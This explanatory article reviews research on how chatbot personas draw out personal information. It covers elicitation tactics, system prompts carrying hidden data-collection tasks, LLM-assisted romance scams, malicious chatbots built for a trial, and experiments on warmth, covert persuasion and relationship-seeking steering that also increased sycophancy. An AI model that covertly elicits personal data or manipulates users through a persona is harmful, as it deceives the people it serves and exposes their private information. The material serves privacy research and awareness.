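# How a chatbot's persona can be used to draw sensitive information out of people

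## What does it mean for a chatbot's persona to extract information?

A chatbot's persona is the character it presents to users, including its name, tone, stated background, and manner of speech. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write replies in conversation. Whoever sets up a chatbot can give the same model almost any character. This choice affects privacy because people may tell one character things they wouldn't tell another or write on a form.

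Suppose a woman who has lost her job signs up with a recruitment website. The site shows her a form with boxes for age, last employer and health problems. She fills in the employer, leaves the other two blank and wonders why anyone wants to know. Now suppose the site instead offers her a cheerful chatbot called Sam that helps with applications. She tells Sam that she needs work she can do sitting down, since her back gave out on night shifts. Sam replies that this sounds exhausting, and asks where she worked and for how long. She answers that she worked at the same warehouse for twenty-six years, since leaving school. Ten minutes later she has a better CV, and the site has her employer, her back injury and her age to within a few years.

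What she told Sam about herself is self-disclosure. Researchers measure it by how much a person reveals, how sensitive the information is and whether it is true. Self-disclosure is distinct from compliance, which means doing what someone asks, such as installing an app. If Sam had asked her to upload a scan of her passport and she had done it, she would have both complied and disclosed.

Whether Sam was also engaged in elicitation depends on what the site wanted. Elicitation means steering a conversation so that a person gives information without noticing that anyone is collecting it. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines it similarly, as gathering, without raising suspicion, facts that are not readily available. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) warns defence contractors' staff about it in a leaflet, *Elicitation* (2021). According to the leaflet, the elicitor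 knows beforehand what information they want, and harmless pieces collected over a long period can add up to it. The methods it lists include flattery, feigned ignorance and trading confidences, where the elicitor shares something so that the target feels bound to share something back. Trading confidences relies on reciprocity, the tendency to return what one receives.

Social engineering is the wider term, for getting people to give up information, money or access by manipulating them instead of breaking into a system. NIST's *social engineering* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects several definitions. Some cover little more than tricking people out of passwords, while the broadest takes in anyone who deceives a person by first winning their confidence. Pretexting is social engineering that relies on an invented identity and situation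 to make a request seem legitimate. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*, a topic page from the engineers' association, gives the example of someone posing as a support technician or an auditor. (US law uses the word more narrowly, mainly for obtaining financial or telephone records under false pretences.)

If the recruitment agency did not exist, the job search would be a pretext, and the woman could expose it by calling the agency on a number she had found herself. Checking a request through a contact route that the requester did not supply is called separate-channel verification. Security awareness training tries to build habits like this through teaching and exercises, to help people resist social engineering. If the agency were real, the check would do her little good, because the call would confirm that Sam works for the company it claims to work for.

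Two further terms describe how the user sees the chatbot. Perceived warmth is the user's judgement that the chatbot is friendly and means well, which is separate from whether it seems competent. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. The woman may find Sam warm without believing that it has feelings.

### How a system prompt sets the persona

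Sam's character comes from a system prompt, a set of instructions written in ordinary language. Whoever deploys a chatbot gives the model these instructions, and the user normally does not see them. Each time the woman sends a message, the site's software passes the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and her new message. The model writes a reply that fits all of them, and she sees only that reply. Sam stays in character because the same instructions apply at every turn.

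Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts, some of them leaked, from companies' own publications and public collections. They sorted the contents into seven topics, including the AI's role and identity and its style of communication. Role and identity accounted for over 40 per cent of the text segments in prompts for single-purpose chatbots and over 25 per cent in prompts for general assistants. Operators can change a persona by editing a few lines. xAI revised the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times within one week in July 2025, and one of the passages it altered gave Grok "a fantastic sense of dry humor".

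When the operator's instructions conflict with the user's, the operator's normally take precedence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. It also acknowledges that users may not know the developer's messages exist, and that the two parties' goals may differ. Neumann and colleagues report that most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and that some tell the model to refuse requests to reveal them. Providers have legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting proprietary methods and making safety rules harder to get around, but the same secrecy also protects an operator who has something to hide.

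*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the problem by writing the system prompt as a pair, S = (T<sub>p</sub>, T<sub>h</sub>). T<sub>p</sub> is a public task, such as acting as a travel assistant, and T<sub>h</sub> is a hidden one, such as finding out personal facts about the user. In each round the user sends a message, and the model produces a public reply and a hidden response. The hidden response goes only to the operator and can include what the model has inferred about the user so far. The user has to judge the operator's purpose from the public replies alone, which is difficult because an honest careers adviser, for example, would also ask how long someone had been in her last job.

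Publishing the system prompt would reveal only the purposes written in it. A site could give Sam innocent instructions and sell the transcripts afterwards.

### Who stands behind the persona

When a criminal uses an LLM to pose as a person, the victim does not know that there is a chatbot at all. In romance-baiting scams, fraudsters pretend to be a friend or lover for weeks before steering the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside such operations, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. One described having to obtain a target's name, age, job, city, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations, so that the team could decide whether to continue the scam.

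The maker of a deceptive chatbot app can tell users that they are talking to software while hiding that its purpose is to collect their information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built such chatbots for a trial, described in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They note that several platforms let outsiders publish one with just a system prompt. OpenAI's store alone held more than three million custom chatbots, though that figure doesn't separate deceptive ones from honest ones.

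The case is less clear for a lawful company that gains from what users tell its product. It may formally hide nothing, since its privacy policy states what it keeps, but *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) found in a survey of 267 US chatbot users that few people read such policies. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, for example, has introduced personalised advertisements that draw on the context of a conversation. OpenAI has also publicly committed to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good, and it restates this commitment in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A commitment about how the model writes its replies does not settle how the company uses the conversation.

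Users seem to care about that difference. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 conclusions that a model had drawn from their chat histories. The participants were mostly curious and generally comfortable with the provider holding such conclusions, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. The sample was small, and people willing to give researchers their chat histories are probably less guarded than most.

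"Extraction" may be too strong a word for some lawful products. A scammer's intent is clear, but a company may choose a warm persona only because customers like it. The extra disclosure is then a by-product, even if the company profits from it.

### How the information gets out

The woman volunteered her back injury. She gave her employer and length of service because Sam asked. Nobody mentioned her age, but a model can infer it from her twenty-six years of work since leaving school. A persona affects each of these three ways of getting information differently, and each calls for a different defence.

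People often volunteer personal information to chatbots without being asked for it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports personal information in 428,865 messages, or 34.5 per cent, of a large set of real chat logs. Direct statements of age (1.5 per cent) and gender (0.3 per cent) were rare. People revealed themselves in passing, while asking for help with study, money, relationships or health. The 34.5 per cent figure is best read as an estimate, because an LLM labelled the messages and it is not always clear what a message discloses. Someone who describes feeling afraid, for example, has not disclosed a diagnosis by doing so. A persona can raise the share without asking any questions if people talk longer or more freely to a character they like.

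To lead someone to reveal information, a chatbot has to ask questions or make remarks that invite an answer, and its persona is meant to make these seem natural. According to the DCSA leaflet, this works between humans because people want to seem polite and helpful, even to strangers, and tend to underestimate what their information is worth. Experiments are needed to show how far those habits carry over to conversations with a machine.

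A model can also infer facts that the user never disclosed. Monteiro and colleagues describe inference as a second step, after the system has extracted the facts that the user did state. For example, a model can make a plausible guess about a user's job and health from a request for help with a sick-leave email, even if the request describes neither. In an example from Staab and colleagues, someone complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. When guessing eight attributes, including income, location and sex, from real Reddit profiles, the best model of 2023 was right on its first guess up to 85 per cent of the time. The persona contributes less directly to inference, by keeping the person talking and so giving the model more text to infer from. An operator can also combine questioning with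 inference by having the chatbot ask harmless questions whose answers support a sensitive conclusion.

### What studies measure

Claims that a persona "works" can rest on any of six outcomes.

| Outcome | What researchers record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Separate personal facts in the conversation | Whether the facts matter, or are true |
| Sensitivity | How much harm or embarrassment a fact could cause | Who receives it, which can change the answer |
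| Truthfulness | A match with existing records, or the person's own later account | Facts for which no record exists |
| Trust | Ratings in a questionnaire | Whether the person would act on that trust |
| Awareness | Whether people notice the collection, or can tell what a model could infer | Whether noticing changes what they say |
| Compliance | The share of people who do what the chatbot asks | Why they did it |

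Collecting more items doesn't always mean collecting better information. By count, a chatbot that learns five hobbies outscores one that learns of a single psychiatric diagnosis, and people who feel interrogated may lie. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, a sympathetic chatbot drew out fewer facts than blunter ones did, but participants reported giving it less false data. Which did better depends on whether the operator wants more data or more accurate data.

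How sensitive a fact is depends partly on who learns it, so a back injury may be more sensitive when disclosed to an employer than to a doctor. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that people's judgements about sharing chatbot data depended mainly on the terms of the sharing, such as consent and anonymity. Many respondents in the same survey discussed sensitive topics with ChatGPT despite clear reservations about its privacy. Gumusel and colleagues found that people had low comfort with sharing personal data, but such attitudes are weak evidence of what the same people type when they want help.

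Gressel and colleagues measured trust and compliance separately in a week-long experiment with 22 participants, each of whom chatted with a human and with an LLM posing as one. Participants gave the LLM higher trust scores and complied with 46 per cent of its requests, compared with 18 per cent of the human's. The sample was very small, and the results do not establish that trust caused the compliance, a link that arguments about warm chatbots often imply. People also do what a stranger asks out of politeness, or because the request looks trivial.

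Someone who knowingly gives up some privacy for better help is making an informed trade, whereas elicitation happens without the person's awareness. People are poor at recognising what their writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short texts and asked which of eight personal attributes an LLM could infer from each. Participants identified the right one 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent expected from random guessing. When they then tried to rewrite the texts to block the inference, they succeeded in 28 per cent of cases. They knew that there was something to look for, but the woman talking to Sam does not. If she declined every personal question from then on, the count of items she disclosed would fall, but the site would still learn about her from the rest of what she wrote.

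## Why do people confide in a machine?

The woman on the recruitment website left the health box on the form blank, yet she told Sam about her back almost immediately. Researchers have two explanations for this. One is that she treats Sam as a social partner and is as polite to it as she would be to a person, so she answers its friendly questions and gives more detail when it expresses sympathy. The other is that she talks freely because Sam is only a machine and will not think less of her. An operator who believed the first explanation would make the chatbot as humanlike as possible, while one who believed the second would leave it plainly mechanical.

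### Treating the computer as a social partner

The first explanation dates from the 1990s. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues repeated experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. In one experiment, which Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) cite as evidence of politeness, people rated a computer tutor more favourably in its presence than away from it. In another, people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. Nass and his colleagues summed up the pattern as "computers are social actors". The phrase is still in use, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the tendency to apply human social rules to computers even when we know they are not human.

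In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed these experiments and concluded that people apply the rules out of habit, without thinking. They rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation. If they are right, a friendly question is enough to trigger the woman's habit of answering, whether or not she believes that Sam has feelings.

Reciprocity is one of these habits. Confiding in another person is usually risky, since the listener could pass on what they hear. The listener can take it as a mark of trust and a hint about how personal the conversation may become. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that people tend to reply at the level of intimacy they receive. That research includes Collins and Miller's 1994 meta-analysis, which found that people who confide become more likeable, and that people confide more in those they like.

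The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor described how this process unfolds over time in their 1973 social penetration theory. Disclosure has breadth, the range of topics, and depth, how personal each one gets, and people usually disclose more personal things as a relationship develops. Kwok and colleagues divide depth into four levels: public facts, preferences, personal meaning and emotional vulnerability. With Sam, the woman might go from the name of the warehouse to her dislike of night shifts, then to what twenty-six years there had meant to her, and finally to her fear that nobody will hire her now. Each step is only a little more personal than the one before, which did her no visible harm. In a 1997 experiment by Arthur Aron and colleagues, pairs of people who answered increasingly personal questions felt closer afterwards than pairs who made small talk.

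In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) tested both principles, reciprocity and sequence, with a computer that asked consumers for intimate information. How likely people were to reveal it depended on whether the computer had first disclosed something itself and on the order of the exchange. In a second experiment, such an exchange also changed how consumers behaved in later interactions. A computer risks nothing by disclosing something, and its disclosure is no evidence of trust. The effect of reciprocity therefore suggests that people respond to a confidence even when the reasons for returning one are missing.

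Later experiments with chatbots have mostly had similar results. According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), people disclose more to chatbots that disclose something themselves, but the reported benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate. Zhan and colleagues built one of the data-collecting chatbots in their trial around this kind of reciprocity.

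### Confiding because it is only a machine

The second explanation is at least as old. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1973 study in which people gave more honest answers about suicidal thoughts to a computer than in traditional assessments. It also cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclose more on computerised forms, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Those forms had no persona, and Gratch, Lucas and colleagues wanted to know whether people would still disclose more to a computer with a face and a sympathetic manner.

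Researchers recruited 239 adults for a spoken interview about their mental health. The interviewer was a virtual human, an animated character on a screen that asked questions, nodded and offered remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers told some participants that the character was fully automated, and others that a person in another room was watching them and controlling it. In both groups, software actually ran some of the interviews and a human operator ran the rest.

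After exclusions, 154 people remained, 77 in each group. Those who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of being judged badly (an average of 16.54, against 18.61 in the other group). They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good to others (56.29 against 59.76). Who actually operated the character made no difference to either score.

These differences are modest. The team also excluded everyone who had not believed its story about the operator, which weakens the comparison because the two groups may no longer have been alike in other ways. The scores come from questionnaires about feelings and self-presentation, not from what people told the interviewer. Lucas and colleagues addressed that gap in a 2014 journal article, evidently about the same experiment. Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that people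 who believed the interviewer was automated showed sadness more intensely, and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

Both groups met the same sympathetic character, so the experiment did not compare the effect of sympathy with that of freedom from judgement. The researchers thought both mattered, according to their university's news site, USC Today.

Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, varied how humanlike the machine was. They recruited 198 students at an American university and analysed the answers of the 165 who passed attention checks. Each student answered a human interviewer, an online survey or one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots began with small talk that fitted what the student had said. A student who mentioned swimming, for example, got a remark about water sports.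 The other two gave stock replies whatever the student said. One chatbot of each kind also had an animated face. All of them then asked the same questions about drinking, diet and exercise. Students in a separate survey had rated the drinking questions as somewhat more sensitive than the others.

| Average answer | Human interviewer | Chatbot, fitting replies | Chatbot, stock replies | Online survey |
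|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days drunk in the past month | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Drinks in a typical week | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Days of exercise in the past week | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

As a group, the chatbots drew more admissions of drinking than the human interviewer did. Among the chatbots, those with more humanlike conversation drew fewer. The difference in days drunk was statistically significant on a one-tailed test, but the difference in weekly drinks was not. Answers about diet and exercise hardly differed. The animated face also had no significant effect, though it played on a loop and did not react to what the student wrote.

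The two kinds of chatbot differed only in the opening small talk, so a few fitting remarks seem to have made students more careful several questions later, probably because the remarks made the chatbot seem more human. In a separate experiment, *An Investigation of Conversational Agent Relevance, Presence, and Engagement*, Schuetzler, Grimes and Giboney (2018) found that fitting replies make a chatbot seem more humanlike and more socially present.

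The researchers did not know how much the students actually drank. They assigned students to groups at random, so the groups probably drank similar amounts, and under-reporting is the natural explanation for the difference in their answers. However, only 114 students talked to a chatbot, and their answers varied widely. The chatbots of 2018 also worked by matching patterns in what people typed. An LLM replies to the point by default, so today's ordinary chatbot resembles the version that received fewer admissions.

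### What people tell LLMs

When researchers ask people why they confide in LLMs, the answers mostly favour the second explanation. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental health disorders, one participant had withheld information from a therapist but was confident that GPT "wouldn't judge me". Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with an LLM than with a counsellor. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field trial of a health app, participants used the app's diary to write about things they would not normally share with other people, such as the death of a relative. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer asked about subjects such as personal finances and crime, and most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with it as with a human.

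People can also put less effort into their answers when no human is listening. Of the 15 participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was observing or evaluating them. But some gave shallower answers, since they felt no obligation to a human interviewer.

People's own accounts of why they confide in a machine may be unreliable. If Nass and Moon are right that social responses to computers are mindless, people will not notice them. Someone who answered Sam out of habit would still, when a researcher asked, give the reason that comes to mind, that a machine doesn't judge. Interviews will therefore tend to favour that explanation even when people are responding out of habit.

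Experiments that vary what people believe about their partner give less consistent results. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised studies with 492 people, using a text version of Aron's escalating questions. Answers written by an LLM created more closeness than answers written by humans, but only when they were labelled as human. Closeness is not the same as disclosure, and a much smaller experiment that did measure disclosure contradicts the 2014 result. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, each participant (there were 22, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*) had two short chats with chatbots and disclosed more to the one they took for a human.

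*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, pooling 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. People disclosed about as much to artificial partners as to human ones, and trusted them about as much. They were clearly less generous towards the artificial partners, for instance when dividing money, and found them less likeable. The claim that people treat computers like people therefore holds for disclosure but not for generosity. Similar average levels of disclosure do not settle which explanation is right, because habit and freedom from judgement could both be at work, with the machine's lack of warmth discouraging disclosure about as much as its lack of judgement encourages it.

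Zhou and colleagues discuss a theory, the threshold model of social influence, that would allow both explanations to be true of the same person. In this model, people's automatic reactions are the same whether they think they are dealing with a human or a machine, but their deliberate social responses are stronger when they believe a human is present. Confiding in someone who has confided in you may be largely automatic, whereas hiding something embarrassing takes deliberate effort. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view in a meta-analysis of how customers respond to automated agents, which they describe as hybrids that people experience as humanlike and as machines at the same time.

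### How conversation hides the risk

Both explanations fit inside a simple model called the privacy calculus: people disclose something when the benefit they expect exceeds the risk they perceive. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) gives emotional relief and practical advice as examples of the benefits, and embarrassment and a bad opinion as examples of the costs. With a chatbot it helps to split the risk in two, so that a person discloses when

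B > R<sub>s</sub> + R<sub>d</sub>

Here B is the expected benefit, R<sub>s</sub> is the social risk that the listener will judge or gossip, and R<sub>d</sub> is the data risk, meaning what the operator, or anyone who obtains the record, might do with it. A likeable persona raises B, and knowing that the listener is only a machine lowers R<sub>s</sub>. Neither changes the actual R<sub>d</sub>, but people act on the risk they perceive, and the data risk is easy to miss in a conversation.

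A form shows all its questions at once, and an empty box can remind people that somebody wants the information. Sam asks for one thing at a time, and each question has an obvious use. The woman gets the benefit in the next reply, while any harm may come months later, from a company she has never heard of.

Users of companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, often seem to consider only the social risk of confiding. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) describes interviews with several users who felt safer with a bot than with friends because it could not spread their secrets. One said of the companion app Replika that there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". That is a sensible view of the risk of gossip, but it doesn't account for the company that runs the app.

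Even a direct assurance from a chatbot may be unreliable. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), a chatbot told some participants that it would not remember what they shared. The researchers logged every message anyway, to fix technical faults and count words, though they did not read the contents. Their purpose was harmless, but participants could not have discovered the log from the conversation.

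The model also assumes that people weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks. If the woman answers Sam out of habit, she may never make that comparison, and explaining the risk more clearly would then protect her less than the model implies.

### What the two explanations predict

Sharing an ordinary fact, such as a job title, carries almost no social risk, whoever asks. A more humanlike manner should therefore make users more willing to share it, because the exchange is more pleasant and triggers the habit of reciprocity. When the fact is shameful, the same manner also raises the social risk, because the user begins to feel that someone is listening, and so it may make the user less willing to share.

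The students' answers about drinking support the second half of that prediction. Their answers about exercise give little support to the first half, since fitting replies did not change them, although a question that takes a single number leaves little room to say more. An online experiment described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute conflicts with the prediction. People gave a chatbot broader and deeper information when its picture was a photo of a woman than when it was a robot or a plain circle.

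Cox and colleagues came closer to a direct test with LLM-written replies, although they varied the chatbot's familiarity rather than its humanlikeness. They had 127 American adults chat on two successive days with a chatbot that presented itself as either a friendly companion who would remember them or a friendly stranger who would not. One conversation was about hobbies and the other about loneliness. When loneliness came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger, rating their comfort at nearly 6 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the companion. For hobbies, comfort did not differ significantly. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how honest they said they had been or in how much they wrote, so the difference in comfort may not have affected what they disclosed.

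The order of the topics mattered too. When people had talked about hobbies on the first day, they were no more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion on the second, and they enjoyed talking about loneliness more with the companion (5.70 out of 7, against 4.77). Social penetration theory would predict this result, which suggests that a humanlike persona puts people off sensitive subjects mainly at a first meeting. But an earlier study that Gratch and colleagues cite found that patients grew more inclined to give socially acceptable answers the longer they dealt with a virtual human, and less inclined to do so with a text-based system.

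## Does a warm persona raise trust, disclosure and compliance?

How friendly a chatbot is and how human it seems can vary independently. Sam, for example, could keep its name and small talk but drop the sympathy. The usual argument for keeping the sympathy is that warmth leads users to trust the chatbot, and trust leads them to tell it more and do more of what it asks.

The idea of warmth comes from research on stereotypes. In the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues published in 2002, people judge each other by warmth (good intentions) and competence (the ability to act on them). Americans in Fiske's studies tended to see elderly people as warm but not competent, and rich people as competent but cold.

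People can judge a chatbot in both ways too, and which judgement matters depends on what they are deciding. The woman has to think that Sam knows about CVs to take its advice on one, but to tell Sam about her back she has to trust its intentions and believe it will not use the information against her. The model therefore gives some reason to expect that warmth matters more for confiding than for taking advice.

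### Warmth and trust

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and competence separately. Of their 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, 58 talked to a chatbot instructed to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each quality. Each person discussed a single topic, such as biology or relationship advice, under all nine combinations of levels, and rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7 after each one. Everyone knew that it was an AI.

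| Rating | Change when warmth rose from minimal to maximal | Change when competence rose from minimal to maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Understanding the user's state of mind | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Human-likeness | +1.3 | No significant change |
| Closeness | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Trust | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| Usefulness | +0.5 | +3.0 |

Participants noticed the warmth and took it as a sign of empathy, but it raised their trust by little more than half a point. Competence raised trust nearly four times as much. Almost all the gain from warmth came in the step from minimal to medium warmth, and going from friendly to very friendly added nothing measurable.

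The comparison overstates how much competence matters in practice, because few companies would release a chatbot with instructions to be incompetent. Raising competence from medium to maximal added only a third of a point to trust. Commercial chatbots already tend to be fairly capable and friendly, so an operator who adjusts the tone of one is probably working in the range where neither quality made much difference.

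The other 57 participants talked to a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Telling it to share the user's feelings had no effect on trust. Telling it to work out what the user was thinking raised trust by half a point. This also raised participants' rating of the chatbot's competence by 0.8 points, but their rating of how well it understood their state of mind by only 0.3, so it may have gained trust mainly by seeming capable.

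Kadambi and colleagues also use "trust" in a narrower sense than the chain of claims requires. They group it with usefulness, as a judgement of the chatbot as a source of knowledge. Someone can trust a chatbot to be right about nineteenth-century history without feeling safe telling it about a diagnosis. The small effect of warmth on trust is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that warmth makes people confide.

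How strongly a chatbot expresses its personality can also affect how people rate it. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 people plan a day in New York with a travel assistant built on GPT-4o. Its instructions set all five of the personality traits that psychologists most often measure (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to low, medium or high, with 50 people at each level. The medium version got the best ratings for trust, likeability, intelligence and three other qualities. It clearly beat the low version on all six, but it clearly beat the high version only on intelligence and likeability, not on trust.

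The low version was disagreeable, careless and tense as well as reserved. Its poor trust score could be due as much to apparent incompetence as to coldness. Because all five traits varied together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of warmth.

### Persuasion and compliance

Higher trust ratings are useful to an operator only if they change what people do. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether warmth helps a chatbot talk people out of following experts. They had 407 UK adults read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants said whether they would approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again. Without telling participants, the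 researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks.

All participants got the same counterarguments. The assistant was warm to about half of them, praising their questions and using emojis. Independently of warmth, it explained its points to about half through their own work, studies or hobbies, so a keen cook might get a kitchen analogy. The table shows the average fall in confidence in the experts, adjusted for differences in personality and experience with AI.

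| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No reference to the user's background | 11.75 | 4.04 |
| Reference to the user's background | 4.16 | 8.15 |

The plain assistant persuaded people most. Adding only warmth reduced persuasion by 7.7 points, and adding only references to the user's background reduced it by 7.6. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain one, and the remaining gap of 3.6 points could be due to chance.

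Statisticians call this pattern a crossover interaction: the effect of one feature changes direction depending on whether the other is present. Its size here is the effect of warmth with background references minus the effect of warmth without them:

(8.15 − 4.16) − (4.04 − 11.75) = 3.99 + 7.71 = 11.70

The size of the interaction is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.3 to 21.1 points. An experimenter who averaged over the background references would have missed the interaction and concluded that warmth makes no significant difference.

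Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suit a warm manner but seem out of place in a neutral one. They also suggest that emojis may have made the warm assistant look less competent, and that praise may have made it look as if it wanted something. They didn't test any of these explanations.

The researchers did examine answer length. References to the user's background lengthened answers from roughly 98 words to 119, and the extra words added nothing about the budget. Such padding may weaken an argument, and it could explain some of the loss of persuasion that the references caused in the neutral tone. It cannot explain the crossover, because the padding was the same in both tones but the references reduced persuasion only in the neutral one. When the researchers allowed for length, the harm from background references alone was no longer statistically significant. The same happened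 to the harm from warmth alone when they allowed for how easy the answers were to read. Length and readability changed along with the references and warmth, so the analysis cannot separate their effects.

The differences in confidence did not carry over to decisions. Of the 291 people who had at first approved the budget, 57 per cent rejected it after the conversation, with no significant difference between the four versions of the assistant. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had at first rejected it switched to approving it. Nobody answered twice without a conversation in between, so some people may have switched because they reconsidered on their own or guessed what the researchers wanted. The decision also concerned an invented city and had no consequences for participants, so it is only a rough measure of compliance with requests such as installing an app.

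The same experiment tested whether warmth works through trust. If it does, its indirect effect is the product

a × b

where a is the effect of warmth on trust and b is the effect of trust on persuasion. For trust in the assistant's honesty, in standardised units, a was −0.025 and b was 0.196, giving an indirect effect of −0.005. For feeling comfortable about relying on it, a was 0.009 and b was −0.200, giving −0.002. Both products are practically zero, because warmth barely changed either kind of trust. The neutral assistant may already have been warm enough, as participants rated its warmth at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the warm one. That fits the levelling-off that Kadambi and colleagues found. The values of b are less secure, since participants rated their trust only after they had decided.

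Some earlier research was more favourable to warmth. Yazan and colleagues cite a survey in China in which warmth had a stronger influence than competence on trust in AI, and a 2020 experiment in which people who found a chatbot warmer gave more to the charity it was promoting. Both findings are correlations, and people inclined to give may simply think better of whoever asks them.

Research on political persuasion also casts doubt on the value of a personal approach. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, in three experiments with over 76,000 people. According to Yazan and colleagues, messages were more persuasive when they contained more information, but not when they were tailored to the individual.

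### Attachment over four weeks

A single chat about flood barriers leaves little time to build rapport. The higher compliance that Gressel and colleagues recorded for an LLM posing as a person came after a week of conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, run at the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

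The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was. A system prompt would have been a weak way to do this, because a user can often talk a model out of its persona. They changed the model's internal processing instead. An LLM turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, to represent the direction from aloof replies towards relationship-seeking ones, and added it to the activations at one layer:

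h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's own activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The chatbot was cold and formal at λ = −1, behaved as normal at λ = 0 and was most relationship-seeking at λ = +1.

Relationship-seeking includes warmth, humour, displays of emotion, claims to have lived through things, and confiding in the user. Steering the model in this direction also made it much more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear). The trial tested these traits together, so any of them could be responsible for its results.

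Participants rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones at the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They did not find the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful. To measure attachment, the researchers asked participants each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking chatbots. Unlike the gap in engagement, this gap widened over the month, as agreement rose for every version but somewhat faster for the relationship-seeking ones.

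Most of that rise came in the last week, when the trial was about to end. The researchers were paying participants, so some of the sadness may have been about losing the work. That could explain a rise in every group, but not why the rise was faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. That difference only just reached statistical significance.

Engagement and attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5, and full strength put people off. Gausen (2025) gives the same summary in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the most effective level.

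Participants might have reported sadness just to be polite, so the researchers also tested their behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot or skip it, and 44 per cent said goodbye. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot. The odds of a farewell were 2.02 times as high after the month as after the single session. Odds are the share who did something divided by the share who did not, so this implies that about 28 per cent of the single-session group said goodbye.

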